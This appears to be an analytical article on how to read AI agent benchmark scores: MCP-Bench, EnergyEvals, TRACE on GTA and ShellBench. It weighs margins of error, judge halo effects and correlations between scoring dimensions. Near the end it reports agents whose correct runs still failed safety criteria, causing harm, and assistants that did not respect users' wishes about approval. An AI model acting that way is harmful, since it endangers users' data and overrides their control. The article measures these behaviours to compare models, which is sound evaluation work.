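Twelve of the 20 models scored between 98.1 and 99.9 percent on schema compliance, but their task fulfilment ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. GPT-4o mini formatted its calls almost as reliably as GPT-5 but completed far less of what users asked for.

Small differences between scores near 100 percent can still matter in long runs. If formatting errors are independent, an agent that formats 98.1 percent of its calls correctly has a 46 percent chance of making 40 calls without a formatting error. At 99.9 percent, the chance is 96 percent. A developer whose agent can't recover from a rejected call should therefore compare the error rates, 1.9 and 0.1 percent.

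Wang and colleagues conclude that models now execute calls about equally well and that planning is what separates them. The first claim is right for the stronger models, but the second is doubtful because other judged scores differ about as much. Between the worst and best models, dependency awareness differs by 0.43, compared with 0.42 each for task fulfilment and tool appropriateness, and 0.53 for grounding. The paper's text gives GPT-5 a dependency awareness of 0.76, but its tables give 0.63 for single-server tasks and 0.68 for multi-server tasks.

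The table of results has no margins of error, so small differences between models may be due to chance. If a model's scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.25, which is a guess, its average over 104 tasks would have a margin of error of about 0.05. Two models' averages would then need to differ by about 0.07 for the difference to exceed its own margin of error. GPT-5's leads over o3 in task fulfilment (0.68 to 0.64) and dependency awareness (0.65 to 0.59) are both smaller than that.

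### Do the abilities go together, or does the judge blur them?

Task fulfilment and tool appropriateness have a rank correlation of 0.99. The two scores order only 7 of the 190 pairs of models differently. Models that choose tools well may also complete more tasks, or the correlation may come from a halo effect, since the judge scores every dimension in response to one prompt.

Some of the relationship between the scores must be real. A program measures schema compliance, so a judge's impression can't affect that score, yet its rank correlation with task fulfilment is 0.92. A high correlation makes sense here because the models range from a small open one to the best commercial one of its time, and a much more capable model is likely to be better at nearly everything.

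A wide range of ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rank correlation between task fulfilment and tool appropriateness is still 0.96 among the seven models with the highest overall scores. For the same models, the correlation between task fulfilment and schema compliance drops to −0.12, but their compliance scores are so close to the ceiling that their order is largely noise.

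The judge also had a summary of the agent's steps but no answer key, so its score for the result could partly reflect the process. Similarly, the judges' trust scores in the study by Oh and colleagues tracked capability.

Scoring rules can produce a correlation too. *Agent Seer* (2026) divides tool calling into four dimensions: whether a tool was needed, which tool the agent chose, the order of the calls and the arguments. Under the judge's instructions for arguments, a wrong parameter name also sets the scores for value, type and format to zero. These scores will fall together whatever the model's abilities, so a correlation between them is partly a result of the rule.

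An evaluator could measure the effect of the single prompt by scoring the same runs again with a separate call for each dimension. If the correlation fell from 0.99 to, say, 0.7, the single prompt would have caused much of the original correlation.

Until someone runs that test, a buyer can't treat GPT-5's first places in task fulfilment, tool appropriateness and dependency awareness as three independent pieces of evidence. The number of tool calls is new information, and it matters to anyone who pays for each call. GPT-5 made 79 calls per task and o3 made 28, with similar task fulfilment.

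A developer may still want scores that add nothing to the ranking of models, because scores on two dimensions can rise and fall together across models but vary separately across one model's runs. Tool selection and tool calling showed this pattern in the study by Jia and colleagues.

### Seven models on EnergyEvals

Akinpelu and colleagues used a separate prompt for each dimension and compared the agents' answers with an expert's. Accuracy in the table runs from 0 to 1, and the other two scores run from 1 to 5.

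| Model | Accuracy | Approach | Source validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.74 ± 0.16 | 2.77 ± 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 3.69 ± 0.17 | 4.02 ± 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 3.94 ± 0.11 | 2.72 ± 0.23 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.49 ± 0.05 | 3.70 ± 0.13 | 2.63 ± 0.20 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 3.74 ± 0.16 | 2.24 ± 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 3.42 ± 0.12 | 2.16 ± 0.20 |
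| GPT-5-mini | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 3.39 ± 0.15 | 3.11 ± 0.33 |

All three dimensions meet the first condition reasonably well. If we treat the margins as 95 percent intervals, accuracy separates 12 of the 21 pairs of models, approach 14 and source validity 15. A few of these separations are borderline, and about one of the 21 comparisons on each dimension would pass by chance even if the models were equal.

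The dimensions also rank the models differently. Accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.6 with approach and 0.4 with source validity. GPT-5-mini, for example, has the lowest accuracy but the second-highest source validity. By comparison, the rank correlation between task fulfilment and tool appropriateness in *MCP-Bench* is 0.99.

Separate prompts may be part of the reason, but the evaluations also differ in their tasks, judges and answer keys. With only seven models, a rank correlation of 0.6 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with true values from about −0.3 to 0.9. The table is good evidence that approach and accuracy can differ, but only weak evidence of how closely they are related.

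The table shows that the top three models were more accurate than the bottom three, but not which of the top three was best. Gemini leads Claude by 0.06, less than the 0.086 needed to conclude that one is more accurate than the other. GPT-5.2's lead in source validity is much clearer, at 0.91 over the next model.

Accuracy and approach scores are least correlated on the 50 quantitative modelling tasks, such as valuing a battery. Their rank correlation is about 0.3 on these tasks, compared with 0.75 on market-data tasks and 0.79 on document tasks. Gemini has the highest accuracy, and Claude has the highest score for approach.

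| Modelling tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.53 ± 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Approach | 3.39 ± 0.47 | 4.32 ± 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Only the difference in approach is clearly larger than the error. The judges preferred Claude's methods, but the two models' accuracy scores were too close to show which was more accurate. The data therefore don't support the claim that Gemini got better answers with worse methods.

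Even the difference in approach scores doesn't prove that Claude's methods were sounder. Gemini may have used sound methods that the expert hadn't suggested, and the prompt's ambiguous label for the expert's steps could have led judges to mark such methods down. A developer choosing between the two models should read some of Gemini's low-scoring runs before ruling it out.

Separate scores also help to explain failures on these tasks. Kimi-K2.5 returned no useful answer on 50 percent of them, DeepSeek V3.2 on 58 percent and GPT-5.2 on only 2 percent. Yet their approach scores were within error of each other, at 3.60, 3.30 and 3.35. Akinpelu and colleagues suspect that Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran out of context, since both can take in less text than the leading closed models. If so, a developer could shorten the tool outputs and try again. Low accuracy alone would have suggested that these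 models couldn't plan the analysis.

An experiment that changes the question or the tools can separate two dimensions more convincingly than a correlation across seven models. Akinpelu and colleagues wrote 61 questions in two versions, one of which named the source to use. For example, one version asked for the difference between average weekday and weekend power prices in Texas, and the other added "based on your ERCOT database".

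Source validity measures something that accuracy doesn't. Naming the source raised source validity for all seven models, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Accuracy rose for three models and fell for four, but the average change was close to zero and no change was larger than the error.

The same result makes source validity a poor reason to choose a model. When the question named no source, Gemini scored 1.84 and GPT-5.2 scored 3.32. Gemini's score rose to 3.88 when the question did name one, an increase larger than the gap between the models. A buyer who needs citations should try asking for them before choosing a model on this score.

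In another test, the agents attempted 30 of the harder tasks with and without the specialised energy tools.

| Model | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without | Approach with tools | Approach without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.13 | 3.88 ± 0.23 | 3.53 ± 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 3.53 ± 0.23 | 3.00 ± 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 3.55 ± 0.31 | 2.55 ± 0.34 |
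| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 ± 0.11 | 0.14 ± 0.08 | 2.85 ± 0.41 | 2.98 ± 0.33 |

Accuracy fell for all seven models, but approach scores didn't always fall too. Kimi's accuracy halved but its approach score hardly changed, perhaps because it still tried a reasonable method but couldn't get the data. Gemini's approach score fell by a full point, much more than the error, but its drop in accuracy was within the error.

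With the tools, Claude scored higher than Gemini on accuracy in these 30 tasks, 0.54 to 0.38, but it scored lower on the modelling tasks. Neither gap is larger than its error. A buyer who saw only one of these tables could easily have picked the model that scored lower in the other.

### Three agents with nearly equal accuracy

Kim and colleagues used TRACE to compare nine agents on GTA, the benchmark of tasks with images and other files. Three of the agents had almost the same accuracy. The grounded-steps column gives the share of steps whose thought contained no unsupported fact. Every process score is an average over four judge models.

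| Agent | Accuracy | Efficiency | Grounded steps | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.528 | 0.933 | 0.978 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.526 | 0.938 | 0.994 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.520 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.80 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that Qwen is more efficient than GPT-4.1 but hallucinates more, and that o3-mini hallucinates very little but performs poorly when a tool fails. They suggest that users could choose a model according to which quality matters most to them. The conclusions about hallucination are the best supported.

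Qwen and GPT-4.1 differ by only 0.01 in efficiency, and which one scores higher depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini scored Qwen higher, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT-4.1 higher. Changing the judge moves GPT-4.1's efficiency score by as much as 0.07.

The biggest apparent difference between models, in adaptivity, is based on few cases. Kim and colleagues scored adaptivity only after an agent had chosen one of four fake tools, so an agent that rarely chose one had few chances to show that it could adapt.

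The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but the decimals reveal a likely one. The four judges gave o3-mini scores of 0.5909, 0.6818, 0.6818 and 0.5455, which are 13, 15, 15 and 12 out of 22. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1 had about 90 cases and Qwen about 64. With 22 cases, the margin on o3-mini's score is

1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375 / 22) = 0.20.

The margin for GPT-4.1 is about 0.08, so the two agents would need to differ by 0.22, but they differ by 0.18. This is some evidence that o3-mini is less adaptable, but a developer should test it on more tool failures before relying on that.

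All four judges ranked the agents in the same order on unsupported facts, with o3-mini best and Qwen worst. On average, 0.7 percent of o3-mini's steps contained an unsupported fact, compared with 2.2 percent of GPT-4.1's and 4.9 percent of Qwen's. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and the judges all read the same runs, so their agreement doesn't amount to four independent tests.

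The overall accuracy score averages results from multiple-choice answers, written answers and tasks that produce images. Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong, but the other two are scored by their similarity to a reference, so an accuracy score of 0.52 doesn't mean that an agent got 52 percent of the tasks right. On the image tasks, o3-mini scored 0.59, GPT-4.1 scored 0.69 and Qwen scored 0.68.

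In the same results, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B are a better example of models that have nearly equal accuracy but behave differently. Their accuracies were 0.37 and 0.39, but their efficiency was 0.78 and 0.90, and all four judges scored Qwen higher. A developer who pays for each tool call would have a good reason to prefer Qwen, the smaller model.

An agent that rarely answers correctly can also get an excellent process score. Mistral 7B had the best grounding score, 0.999, because it avoided unsupported facts by giving up early, but its accuracy was 0.015.

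### Newer models

Koc and colleagues tested 12 models on ShellBench in November 2026, and their results are the most useful here for choosing a model now. ShellBench doesn't divide its criteria into tool usage, correctness and approach, but it does have separate criteria for whether the work was correct and whether the agent avoided harm.

The table shows 7 of the 12 models. The paper gives the pass rate and the share of fully correct runs that failed on safety. Dividing the pass rate by the share that didn't fail on safety gives the rate of fully correct runs.

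| Model | Passed everything | Fully correct | Fully correct runs that failed on safety | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 67% | 6.5% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 66% | 6.8% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 66% | 7.1% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 68% | 13.8% | $0.46 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 51% | 7.1% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 55% | 14.2% | $0.32 |
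| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 38% | 6.8% | $0.36 |

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rate of fully correct runs, though its lead is too small to matter, and it comes fourth on the combined pass rate because of its safety failures. Across all runs, it failed a safety criterion 11.1 percentage points more often than GPT-6 Astra, with a 95 percent interval from 6.4 to 16.1. Some of those runs failed every criterion because the agent left no files. Without them, the gap is 6.8 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.9, which still excludes zero.

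Safety also meets the second condition. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the rate of fully correct runs and safety within those runs is only about 0.2. Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost the same pass rate, but Opus is fully correct more often, and its fully correct runs fail on safety twice as often as Muse's.

Comparing safety only among correct runs can mislead, because the models got different tasks right. Kimi was fully correct in 38 percent of runs, and these may have come mostly from easier tasks with fewer chances to do harm. Its 6.8 percent doesn't show that it would be as safe as Claude Fable 5.2 on the tasks that only Fable got right.

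The judge is another source of doubt. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the runs on 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own. People checked a sample of its verdicts and, on safety criteria, upheld 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. The true rates of unsafe behaviour are therefore probably lower than the published ones. The comparison between models is still valid if the judge wrongly failed all of them at similar rates, but the sample is too small to show whether it did.

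Someone choosing an assistant to handle private email could reasonably prefer any of the top three to Gemini 4 Carbon, and could choose among those three mostly on price. The scores don't show that Gemini does twice as much harm, because every safety failure counts equally and some of the criteria partly measure completeness. A developer already using Gemini would know to work on safety first. Changing the harness probably wouldn't help much, because the choice of harness accounts for 4.7 percent of the variation in safety failures, compared with 75.5 percent for the choice of model.

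A large gap in the combined score can also come partly from one narrow requirement. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate is 27 percentage points higher than Kimi's. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria that required an answer to name its source files, the gap shrank to 19 points. The 19-point gap is more relevant to a buyer who doesn't need the file names.

Oh and colleagues found even larger differences between dimensions in their September 2026 test of assistants that act without waiting for a request. One dimension, timing, measured whether the assistant did urgent work first and put off competing tasks. Claude Opus 5 got this right 52 percent of the time, and every other model less than 20 percent. The models differed much less in how often they respected the user's wishes about approval, with scores from 39 to 52 percent. Someone who needs an assistant to schedule its own work would learn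 far more from the timing score.

A single change to an agent can also raise some scores and lower others. When Oh and colleagues moved Claude Opus 5 from the Claude Code harness to OpenClaw, its capability score rose by 4.6 points and its timing score by 21.1, but its score for respecting the user's wishes about approval fell by 3.8. That drop is small enough to be noise, but if it is real, a developer whose agent can spend money might decide that the better timing doesn't justify it.
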